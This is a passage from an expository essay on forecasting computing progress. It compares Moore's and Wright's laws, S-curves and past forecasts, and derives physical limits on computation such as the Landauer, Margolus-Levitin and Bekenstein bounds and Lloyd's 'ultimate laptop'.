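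They also found that technologies that improve faster are more volatile, which matters for hardware because transistors, memory and disks are among the fastest to improve. At horizons beyond 11 years, they found some evidence that progress tends to be slower than forecast.

The selection of technologies makes the results look better than a real forecaster could expect. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to judge whether it was improving, and so dropped 13 cases, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which to drop. The backtest therefore measures accuracy for technologies that keep improving, and is less informative about the risk that improvement stops.

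Clock speed stopped following its pre-2004 trend and has fallen short of it by a factor of more than 1,000. If its volatility was typical of technologies that improve at that pace, the shortfall is 3.3 standard deviations in the simple model and 2.5 in the model with the carry-over. The bands in the table, though wide, are too narrow for a trend that breaks.

Short records can also mislead because progress often comes in jumps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records to track the best available values of 29 properties of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. Of the episodes of substantial improvement, 78% lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the gain in the three years from the start of an advance came in the first year. A forecaster with five years of data will overestimate the growth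 rate if those years include a jump and underestimate it if they don't. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested forecasts for 204 properties and found that adding information about the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers did not improve them.

### Growth with time or growth with production

Moore's law makes progress a function of time. The main alternative comes from Theodore Wright, who observed in 1936 that the cost of aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. In logarithms, Wright's law is

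y_t = y₀ + ωx_t,

where y_t is the log of the cost and x_t is the log of the total number of units ever made. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated an ω of −0.85 for transistors, so each doubling of cumulative production went with a 44% fall in price.

Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate. They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, and the square root of that error grew by about 0.025 a year under every law they tested. For solar electricity, Moore's law gave an expected error of a factor of 2 after 11 years and about 5 after 21 years. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences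 between laws. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using random-walk versions of both laws, and again found Wright's only slightly better. Their test favored Wright's law because it used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

The two laws perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially. If the log of the cost changes by μ a year and the log of cumulative production grows by r a year, then Wright's law follows, with exponent ω = μ/r. For transistors, μ was −0.498 and r was 0.582, which gives −0.86, almost exactly the value Lafond and colleagues estimated directly.

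As long as production grows smoothly, we cannot tell from the record whether time or production drives the fall in cost. But if the growth rate of cumulative transistor production halved, the price would still fall by a factor of about 145 in ten years under Moore's law, compared with a factor of 12 under Wright's law. Causation may also run the other way, because lower prices can increase sales, as Lafond and colleagues point out.

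### An exponential or the start of an S-curve

All these models assume that growth continues. The most common model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L),

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. When y is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99 and the quantity grows at 99% of its initial rate. The ceiling makes almost no difference until the quantity has come fairly close to it.

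Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every two years. One keeps growing exponentially, and the other two follow logistic curves with ceilings of a million and a thousand.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling 1,000,000 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

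After ten years the three curves differ by 3%. Transistor prices had a yearly volatility of 24%, which would hide such a difference. Yet one of the quantities can still grow 30,000-fold and another only 30-fold.

Better data would not always improve the forecast. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential part would give no information about where such a curve levels off.

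Fitting an S-curve tends to produce a ceiling that is too low. Sandberg and colleagues report that the fits usually place the turning point close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, adds that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. Forecasts of peak oil are the best-known example. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many others later predicted an imminent peak, but production kept rising. The S-curves that Burg and Ausubel fitted to their chip density data up to 2013 also gave too low a ceiling, about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 has about 65 million per square millimetre (54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres).

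Researchers now disagree in the same way about AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fitted an exponential curve to the length of the tasks that 12 leading models could complete. The fit had an R² of at least 0.96, but the researchers wrote that the data made it essentially impossible to predict when or whether growth would level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to such measurements instead and inferred that sustained exponential growth would require new breakthroughs.

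A forecaster who knows the ceiling from another source has one fewer parameter to estimate. For some measures, a ceiling can be derived from physics, but it is usually so high that it doesn't affect the curve for a long time. Lloyd's limit for memory was 21 orders of magnitude above the memory of laptops in 2000. If memory doubled every two years, a logistic curve with that ceiling would stay within 1% of an exponential for about 126 years.

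### Do successive technologies keep the curve exponential?

Kurzweil answers the S-curve problem by arguing that a forecaster need not know where any one technology levels off. He counts five technologies, or paradigms, in the history of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each follows an S-curve, but the envelope, the curve running along the top of them all, keeps growing exponentially.

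Kurzweil's evidence is his plot of 49 machines, which he describes as famous. Fame is a poor rule for choosing data because machines that offered bad value for their time were less likely to become famous, so the plot probably shows less scatter than the market did. Burg and Ausubel's rule of taking the densest chip of each year is better because others can repeat it. But Kurzweil's choice of machines cannot account for the overall growth, since his fitted formula rises by 14 orders of magnitude over the twentieth century, and different machines might have moved individual points by one or two.

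It is hard to say how many S-curves the record contains. Kurzweil treats the whole era of integrated circuits as one. Burg and Ausubel described the same era first with two S-curves and then with six, and the version with six fitted best. In each of the six, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. This is decent evidence that progress comes in bursts, but weaker evidence for linked S-curves as a law, because almost any rising series will fit a chain of S-curves if the analyst can choose how many to use. Such a fit also can't be used to predict the next S-curve.

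Kurzweil expects a successor because he thinks technology evolves. Better computers help engineers design better ones, while human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. This explains why people will keep searching for a successor, but it doesn't show that one exists.

Of the five technologies, each of the first four gave way to a successor. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short run of successes, gives a probability of 5/6 that the next change will happen and 5/9 that the next four all will. People study computing because it kept improving, so these estimates are probably too high. In aviation, the cruising speed of airliners stopped rising after jets replaced propellers. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but it retired in 2003 and no faster airliner replaced it. Within computing, nothing has restored the growth of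 clock speed in 22 years.

Data from after 2001 can test Kurzweil's theory because he could not have used them to build it. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over when flat chips reached their limits in the 2010s. Silicon transistors still do nearly all the world's computing in 2026, but price-performance has kept growing, so the overall trend was more reliable than his forecast of what would sustain it. Growth has not accelerated as he predicted. His formula has a shrinking doubling time that should now be about 11 months, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips corresponds to 1.7 years.

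### Well-known forecasts and their outcomes

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, predicted chips with 65,000 components by 1975. He based the forecast on a line through just five points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He claimed little beyond the ten years, calling the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" in a passage reprinted in *Moore's Law proposed* by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

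Moore forecast that chip complexity would double ten times in ten years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, it doubled nine times, so his forecast was too high by a factor of 2. That error is smaller than the typical ten-year error, a factor of 3.7, that Farmer and Lafond's formula gives for five years of data and the volatility of transistor prices.

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) revised his forecast, expecting the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade and chips to have several million components within ten years. The one-megabit memory chips that went into production in the mid-1980s had about two million, a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. Moore separated past growth into its causes, including larger chips, finer lines (down from 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975) and cleverer layouts. He saw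 that layouts had little wasted space left to remove, so he could predict a slowdown that no curve fitted to the earlier points would have shown.

Intel's expectations for clock speed were much less accurate. Around 2000, the company expected its processors to reach 10 GHz within about a decade. That was cautious compared with the trend of the 1990s, when clock speeds doubled about every 1.9 years. At that rate, Intel's processors would have gone from 1.5 GHz, the speed of the Pentium 4 in late 2000, to 10 GHz by about 2006. Intel cancelled its next high-speed design in 2004, and its desktop processors still ran at less than 4 GHz in 2011.

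Moravec forecast that cheap machines would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022, cost $1,599, or a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which is 83 million MIPS if each operation counts as one instruction. Its speed on 8-bit arithmetic is more than six times Moravec's target. On ordinary processor instructions, the forecast is still far too high. A desktop processor with 16 cores at 5 GHz, each completing four instructions per cycle, reaches about 320,000 MIPS.

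Kurzweil put the brain's capacity 200 times higher, at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012. He also expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023. The RTX 4090 is 240 times too slow on 32-bit arithmetic and 30 times too slow on 8-bit arithmetic. If price-performance keeps growing at 49% a year, closing the gap will take about 14 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 9 for 8-bit.

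Predictions that progress was about to slow or stop have also failed. In 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments greatly underestimated how many logic gates would be produced ten years later, according to Burg and Ausubel. The engineers' warnings of the mid-1970s and the estimate that shrinking would end by about 2012 were premature. Transistor counts have kept rising, though more slowly, past 2019, Kurzweil's latest date for the end of Moore's law. Moore admitted in 2005 that he had thought several times that the end had come, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015).

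People who predicted an early end to the trend generally pointed to a real obstacle, which the industry then worked around. The forecasts that overshot relied on a growth rate that did not last, or on a measure whose physical basis was about to disappear. These are famous cases, so they cannot show how often each kind of error occurs. They support allowing for error in both directions, with somewhat more allowance for slower progress than forecast beyond ten years, where Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts also tended to be too optimistic.

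## Calculating the limits set by physics

Limits calculated from physics do not depend on how well a curve fits past data. Physicists have derived limits on the energy an operation uses, the number of operations per second, the number of bits in memory and the speed of signals. The derivations use a few constants of nature and little beyond school physics. Each also depends on assumptions, which forecasters tend to omit when they quote the result.

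### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat. His argument uses entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. If W arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

1. A memory bit holds 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
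2. Erasing resets the bit to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state is now possible, and k ln 1 is zero.
3. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt can power at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second. The calculation assumes the bit is completely unpredictable. Erasing a bit that is already 0 nine times out of ten removes less than half as much entropy, and the minimum heat falls in proportion.

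The limit applies only to erasing information. John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release kT ln 2, but Lloyd explains why that was wrong. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output reveals the input, and the number of possible states stays the same. AND takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so AND erases information. The laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one, so the lost information must go somewhere, and it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

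Today's chips are far above the Landauer limit. Volkan Gurses wrote in MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) that the easy shrinking of transistors has stalled but that the laws of physics leave plenty of room for improvement. The magazine article that this note introduced puts current chips less than six orders of magnitude above the limit, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The Rubin accelerator draws 3.2 kilowatts and performs 17.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so each operation takes 1.8 × 10^-13 joules, or 64 million times the limit. But each operation passes through a few hundred logic gates, so a single gate uses perhaps a few hundred thousand times the limit, which is consistent with the article's figure.

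### Computing without erasing

If only erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, a computer that never erased anything could in principle run on almost no energy. Reversible computing would do this with gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs, such as the Toffoli gate. That gate takes three bits, X, Y and Z, passes X and Y through unchanged, and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts at 0, the third output is X AND Y, so the gate computes AND while preserving X and Y.

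The leftover inputs pile up, and wiping them would bring back the cost. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to dispose of them:

1. The computer runs the program forwards and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the program backwards, which returns all the intermediate results to their starting values.

The computer is left with only the answer and the original input, and it has erased nothing. Lloyd compares the energy to a loan, because the battery that supplies it to the gate recovers it after the operation. Superconducting circuits have moved bits along a register while dissipating less than kT ln 2 per step. This doesn't violate Landauer's limit, because moving a bit doesn't erase it.

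The main drawback of reversible computing is its slowness. An ordinary circuit turns the energy stored on a wire into heat each time it switches. A reversible circuit recovers most of that energy by changing the voltage gradually, and the energy it loses per operation is roughly proportional to its switching speed. If reversible gates run at a tenth of their former speed, each operation gives off a tenth of the heat and each gate does a tenth as many operations per second, so each gate gives off a hundredth as much heat per second. The same cooling system can then serve 100 times as many gates, which together do ten times as many operations per second. But the buyer has to pay for 100 times the hardware, and a calculation whose steps must run in sequence takes ten times as long. Bennett's method also at least doubles the number of steps and needs memory for all the intermediate results.

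Errors set a minimum on the heat a computer releases, because correcting a flipped bit erases information. If ε errors occur per second, the computer must release at least ε × kT ln 2 joules per second, however its gates are designed. Frank (2002) concluded in *The Physical Limits of Computing* that reversible computing may help in certain ways but has basic limits of its own.

### How close experiments have come

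Experimenters have approached or reached the Landauer limit with micrometre-sized beads held in laser beams, fairly large superconducting loops and single-molecule magnets. None of these looks much like computer memory, but the most recent result, from October 2026, concerns a device that could conceivably be used as memory.

In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026), Fridman, Keren and colleagues used a niobium strip 55 nanometres thick, cooled to 4.2 kelvin. At that temperature niobium is a superconductor, and a magnetic field can pass through it only in tiny whirlpools of current called vortices. Flaws in the metal trap a vortex. Where two traps lie a few nanometres apart, the vortex can sit in either, and its position can represent a 0 or a 1.

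The heat from one such hop is too small for existing thermometers to detect, so Fridman and colleagues pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic microscope sensitive to movements of about 0.3 nanometres. When the vortex lags behind the force, a graph of force against position forms a loop. The area of the loop is the work done in each cycle, which equals the heat released.

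The vortex hops twice in each cycle, there and back. An erasure takes at most one hop, and half a hop on average, because an unknown bit is already in the right place half the time. The measured work is therefore about four times the work of erasure. To check this, Fridman and colleagues simulated the erasure itself, using a model that matched their measurements. The simulated erasure took about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 operations per second. They expect it to take about ten times the limit at 250 million per second, the fastest they think the vortex could move.

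Five times the limit at 4.2 kelvin is 2 × 10^-22 joules, some 2,000 times less than the roughly 4 × 10^-19 joules that earlier researchers had estimated for an operation on a single vortex. However, this figure comes from a simulation of erasure, and the pair of traps that needs so little energy is a very poor memory. Without any push, the vortex hopped between the traps at random about 7,000 times a second, so at 150,000 operations per second the bit would survive for about 20 operations. Other pairs of traps in the same film would hold a bit almost forever, but moving the vortex in them took much more work.

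The work fell below the Landauer limit in some runs, when the force changed more slowly than the vortex hopped on its own. The vortex then had time in each cycle to return to a random position and absorb heat from its surroundings. A vortex that randomises before the cycle ends isn't storing information, so the limit for erasure does not apply to it.

Cooling does not get around the limit either. Because kT ln 2 is proportional to temperature, the minimum is 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at 300 kelvin. But even an ideal refrigerator spends 70 joules to pump one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin up to 300, and adding that energy brings the total back to the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators use several times more energy, and Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that cooling considerably shrinks the million-fold advantage claimed over today's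 chips.

### The maximum speed

Energy also limits how fast a computer can work, for a reason that comes from quantum mechanics. To flip a bit, a device has to move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. A system whose energy has a single exact value never changes observably. Change requires a mixture of energies, and the simplest mixture has equal parts of energy 0 and energy E₁. The two parts drift out of step at a rate of E₁/ħ radians per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. Once they are half a turn apart, after a time πħ/E₁, the system is in a perfectly distinguishable state. Its average energy E is half of E₁, so

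t = πħ / 2E,

and the system can make 2E/πħ such changes per second.

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that no mixture with the same average energy is faster. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, give the proof in a short form:

1. Let p_n be the probability that the system has energy E_n, and write x_n for E_n t/ħ. The system is perfectly distinguishable from its starting state only when the sum of p_n cos x_n and the sum of p_n sin x_n are both zero.
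2. For every x from zero upwards, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).
3. Multiplying by p_n and adding up over all the energies gives, at the moment when both sums vanish, 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ.
4. Therefore t ≥ πħ/2E.

They also showed that only an equal mixture of two energies reaches the limit exactly, although other mixtures can come arbitrarily close. An older bound has the same form but uses the spread of the energies instead of the average, and both bounds apply at once.

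In the formula, E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and the forces acting on the system must stay constant. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, states the result under this condition for perfectly distinguishable states. Levitin and Toffoli mention extensions to gates driven from outside. Operations that cycle through many states run at half the maximum rate.

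The energy in the Margolus-Levitin formula is the energy present in the machine, not the energy it dissipates. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* points out that a device has to invest energy in flipping a bit but need not lose any of it. The Margolus-Levitin bound therefore limits operations per second for each joule present in the machine, while the Landauer limit restricts erasures per joule of heat released.

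The quantum bound permits 6 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule of energy. A switch working at 5 GHz needs only 8 × 10^-25 joules to satisfy it, about 1/3,500 of the Landauer limit at room temperature, so the bound does not explain why clock speeds stalled. Parallel processing cannot raise the total rate, because dividing the same energy equally among a thousand gates makes each gate a thousand times slower.

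### The maximum memory

A memory of I bits has 2^I possible states, and setting W equal to 2^I in Boltzmann's formula gives

I = S / (k ln 2).

A piece of matter's maximum memory therefore follows from its maximum entropy. Lloyd estimated that entropy for one kilogram in one litre by assuming that all the mass becomes thermal radiation, which has an energy of 7.57 × 10^-16 × T⁴ joules per cubic metre at a temperature of T kelvin.

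1. One kilogram has an energy of mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules.
2. Packed into a thousandth of a cubic metre, that is 9.0 × 10^19 joules per cubic metre, which requires a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin.
3. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, which comes to 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin.
4. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

The estimate includes only photons, but adding other kinds of particle would change it little. Lloyd calculates that 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold.

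In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a more general ceiling by considering what happens when an object falls into a black hole. A black hole has an entropy proportional to its surface area. If the object carried in more entropy than the hole gained, total entropy would fall and the second law would fail. To prevent this, an object of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

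I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so for one kilogram the Bekenstein bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits. That is 11 orders of magnitude more than Lloyd's figure. Lloyd's is an estimate of what known kinds of matter and radiation could store, and Bekenstein's is a ceiling that no arrangement can exceed. A forecaster who swapped one for the other would add 36 doublings to the wait.

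Black holes reach the Bekenstein bound, but they store little information for their mass. One kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres and hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5 petabytes, which a few racks of ordinary disks can store. It would also evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Physicists don't know whether the information could be retrieved, because they have no complete theory of quantum gravity.

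### The speed of light

No signal travels faster than 3.0 × 10^8 metres per second. Light covers 6 centimetres in one tick of a 5 GHz clock, so this limit already affects the design of large chips. It would severely restrict a computer that reached the other limits. A signal needs 0.33 nanoseconds to cross a machine 10 centimetres wide, and in that time each bit of Lloyd's kilogram would flip about ten billion times. The parts would have to work almost independently, and a calculation that needed constant exchange between them would gain very little from the machine's speed.

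The speed of light also limits input and output. At best, all the stored information leaves through the computer's surface at that speed. Even then, Lloyd's machine would perform roughly ten billion operations for each bit that enters or leaves.

Signals take less time to cross a smaller computer. Compressing the one-kilogram computer therefore lets it do a larger share of its work in sequence, but reduces its memory. Expanding it has the opposite effects.

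### Lloyd's laptop as an endpoint

The most quoted limit applies these results to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which Lloyd called the "ultimate laptop". Its mass-energy of 9.0 × 10^16 joules allows at most 2E/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, and it can store at most 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

To reach this limit, the computer has to use the energy normally stored in the mass of its atoms. Releasing the energy in one kilogram all at once would equal an explosion of about 21 million tonnes of TNT. The computer's memory would be a plasma, a gas of charged particles and radiation, about 40 times hotter than the centre of the Sun. No solid material could contain the plasma, and the computer's operator would need to control every particle in it.

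The machine must also correct its errors. It can get rid of wrong bits only by radiating them from its surface, so it can handle at most about one error in ten billion operations. Lloyd found that even at that error rate, it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and exchange its entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. He concluded that a real machine would have to run below the maximum speed that the laws of physics allow.

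The ultimate laptop would also have to be almost perfectly reversible. If each operation erased one bit into surroundings at room temperature, the laptop would give off 1.5 × 10^30 watts of heat, the output of 4,000 Suns. Under the Landauer limit, an ordinary, irreversible computer running on one kilowatt can erase at most 3.5 × 10^23 bits per second, which is 27 orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop's rate of operations.

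The figure is a sound upper bound, but it is nearly useless for predicting where the trends will lead. Chip makers have been improving solid objects, and continuing that work would not lead to a controlled explosion. Lloyd offers a more sensible limit for matter that stays solid. One kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and electrical forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic at about 10^15 operations per bit per second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second.

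Some physical systems already operate at the quantum speed limit for the energy they use. In experimental computers based on nuclear magnetic resonance, each nucleus stores one bit and flips as fast as its magnetic energy allows. But that energy is a tiny fraction of the energy in the nucleus's mass, so these computers are not fast even though each bit flips at its limit.

### Turning a limit into a date

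The formula for the wait is the one from the start of the argument, with a physical limit as the target:

years left = doubling time × log₂(limit / present value).

A gap of n orders of magnitude therefore takes 3.32 × n × T years.

*Media Monitor* reports that Gurses's article puts the gap in speed at about 35 orders of magnitude and calls it the least bridgeable of the gaps considered. Dividing Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second by 10^35 gives about 5 × 10^15, which matches the speed of a single AI accelerator. Closing the gap would take about 116 doublings, or 233 years if speed doubles every two years, until about 2259.

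| Target | Gap in orders of magnitude | Doublings | Years if T = 18 months | Years if T = 2 years | Years if T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, energy per operation | 6 at most | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Solid matter, 10^40 operations per second | 24.3 | 81 | 121 | 161 | 242 |
| Ultimate laptop | 35 | 116 | 174 | 233 | 349 |
| Ultimate laptop, limit 1,000 times lower | 32 | 106 | 159 | 213 | 319 |

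A thousandfold error in the limit changes the estimated date by ten doublings, or 20 years if each doubling takes two years. If each doubling takes three years instead, the limit is reached 116 years later. As with Moravec's forecast for the brain, the date depends far more on the growth rate than on the target.

Lloyd's limit counts single logical steps, like flipping a bit, while a FLOP on 16-bit numbers takes something like a thousand such steps. A forecaster can easily forget to convert between the two, and dividing the limit by a speed in FLOP/s then overstates the gap by about three orders of magnitude.

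Lloyd's limit is for a one-kilogram computer, the "ultimate laptop", so a fair comparison uses a supercomputer's speed per kilogram. Perkowitz reports in *The physics of novel computation* that today's supercomputers perform nearly 10^18 operations per second. A supercomputer weighs hundreds of tonnes. At 300 tonnes, its speed per kilogram is about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, which is 38 orders of magnitude below the limit. Closing that gap would take about 254 years at a two-year doubling time. Without the adjustment for mass, the gap is 33 orders of magnitude and would take 217 years to close.

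All these dates assume that the doubling time never changes, though Koomey found that Moore's law is already slowing. If speed now doubles in two years and each later doubling takes 1% longer than the one before, the 116 doublings to the ultimate laptop would take about 435 years instead of 233. Nobody could detect a drift that small in the available records, so an estimated date in the 23rd century mostly reflects the assumption of a constant doubling time.

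### Two end dates five centuries apart

Physicists have nonetheless given dates for the end of Moore's law. Krauss and Starkman's limit of 600 years is the longest. When his 2009 paper with Toffoli came out, Levitin told reporters that it would take "about 75 to 80 years to achieve this quantum limit", according to ABC News' *Computers to Get Faster Only for 75 More Years*. The paper itself contains a theorem about quantum states but gives no date.

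Krauss and Starkman considered all of the universe that a civilisation could ever use. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, distant galaxies eventually move out of reach, which limits the energy that anyone could collect in one place, by converting matter to radiation and beaming it back, to about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The same expansion fills space with a faint glow at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that takes a constant supply of energy. At this temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. Dividing the total energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

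That division assumes that processing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, but this minimum applies only to erasing a bit or sending it down a noisy channel. A reversible computer could do many operations on the same bit. However, Krauss and Starkman got the same number from the maximum entropy of the collected energy, so it still limits how much information the civilisation could store.

The 600-year estimate is also too long because it counts 400 doublings from a single bit to 10^120, as if computing had not yet begun. Lloyd estimated that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations. Starting from that figure leaves about 295 doublings, which take a little over 440 years at 18 months each.

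Levitin's date is for reaching a far smaller target. Popular Science's *Scientists Find Fundamental Maximum Limit for Processor Speeds* (2009) reported that a perfect quantum computer would outdo the fastest processors of the day by 10 quadrillion. Taken as a factor of 10^16, this is 53 doublings, which would take 80 years at 18 months each, until 2089. The growth rate is again the weak point. ABC News reported that the fastest processors had become about 30 times faster in ten years, which means speed doubled about every two years. At that rate, 53 doublings would take 108 years.

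Both calculations fit a doubling time of about 18 months, so their results differ almost entirely because they use different limits. Krauss and Starkman allowed the computer to consume everything within reach, while Levitin's factor of 10^16 implies a machine with only a modest amount of energy. The limit for Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" lies between the two. A good processor in 2009 performed about 10^11 operations per second, so the ultimate laptop was 132 doublings, or 198 years, away.

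Some estimates are shorter. Frank wrote in 2002 that many fundamental limits were only a few decades away, which is plausible for the Landauer limit but for almost nothing else in the table. Popular Science reported Scott Aaronson's guess that Moore's law would end within 20 years, even with quantum computers. Reaching the quantum speed limit in that time would take 53 doublings, or one every four and a half months, so Aaronson must have expected something else to stop the trend.

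## Finding the limit that stops a trend first

A trend stops at the lowest limit above it, and higher limits don't affect when it stops. Suppose a measure doubles every two years, and limits lie 2, 6 and 35 orders of magnitude above its present value. The measure reaches the lowest limit in 13 years, and revising the highest by a factor of a million would not change that date. If engineers get around the lowest limit, the trend can continue for another 27 years before it reaches the next.

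### Loose and tight limits

Markov sorts limits by how closely practical machines can approach them. A tight limit obstructs long-term improvement in something engineers care about, while a loose one is too far away to do so. The limits of Lloyd and of Krauss and Starkman are loose. By Markov's account, they would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 and 600 years, respectively. In 2014 the industry's own roadmap projected only 10 to 20 more years, for reasons of technology and cost.

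Nearby limits have often been poor predictors of when a trend will end, however, because engineers have got round many of them. Markov gives the example of diffraction, which blurs the image when chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. The finest detail is about λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. For lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.4, this comes to 69 nanometres, so the lasers should have failed at the 65-nanometre generation. But chip makers used them down to the 14-nanometre generation by lighting the mask at an angle, distorting its pattern so that the blurred image came out right, and splitting dense patterns between several exposures.

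Diffraction still limits how closely lines can sit in a single exposure. The generation names make the lines sound closer together than they were, since the finest wires in a 14-nanometre process were still about 50 nanometres apart.

Markov's other case is the insulating layer between a transistor's gate and the channel that carries the current. By 2014 this layer was only a few atoms thick, so current leaked through it and a few missing atoms could change how a transistor behaved. Designers responded by standing the channel up as a thin fin and wrapping the gate around it. In this design, called a FinFET, the gate controls the current better, so the insulating layer can be thicker.

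Markov concludes that the key to getting round a limit is understanding its assumptions. The diffraction limit applied only to a single exposure, and the insulating-layer limit applied only to a flat transistor. The limit that stalled clock speeds depends on far fewer assumptions. It comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so it applies to FinFETs as well as flat transistors, and engineers have still not got round it. Before treating a limit as binding, a forecaster should therefore list what designers would have to give up to get round it.

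### A ceiling on energy efficiency

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule today's kind of chip could ever perform. CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits. It pairs n-type transistors, which a high gate voltage turns on, with p-type transistors, which a low one turns on. The model adds up the energy that one 4-bit operation uses in transistors and in wires:

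E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Here Q is the energy to switch one transistor, N the number of transistors that switch per operation, C the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the length of wire per transistor and V the supply voltage. The model assumes that each switching transistor charges one wire.

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
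| Transistors (and wires) per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2 × 10^-11 F/m | 2 × 10^-10 F/m |
| Wire length per transistor, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

**Switching.** Ho and colleagues start from the Landauer limit, which they give as 4 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. That is kT, while the limit is kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The error hardly matters, because a reliable switch needs far more energy than either. If the energy barrier that holds a bit in place is only kT ln 2 high, thermal noise flips the bit in about half of all attempts. At 10 kT the chance is one in 22,000, and at 100 kT it is negligible. Ho and colleagues therefore added one or two orders of magnitude for reliability, then widened the range slightly to cover other published estimates.

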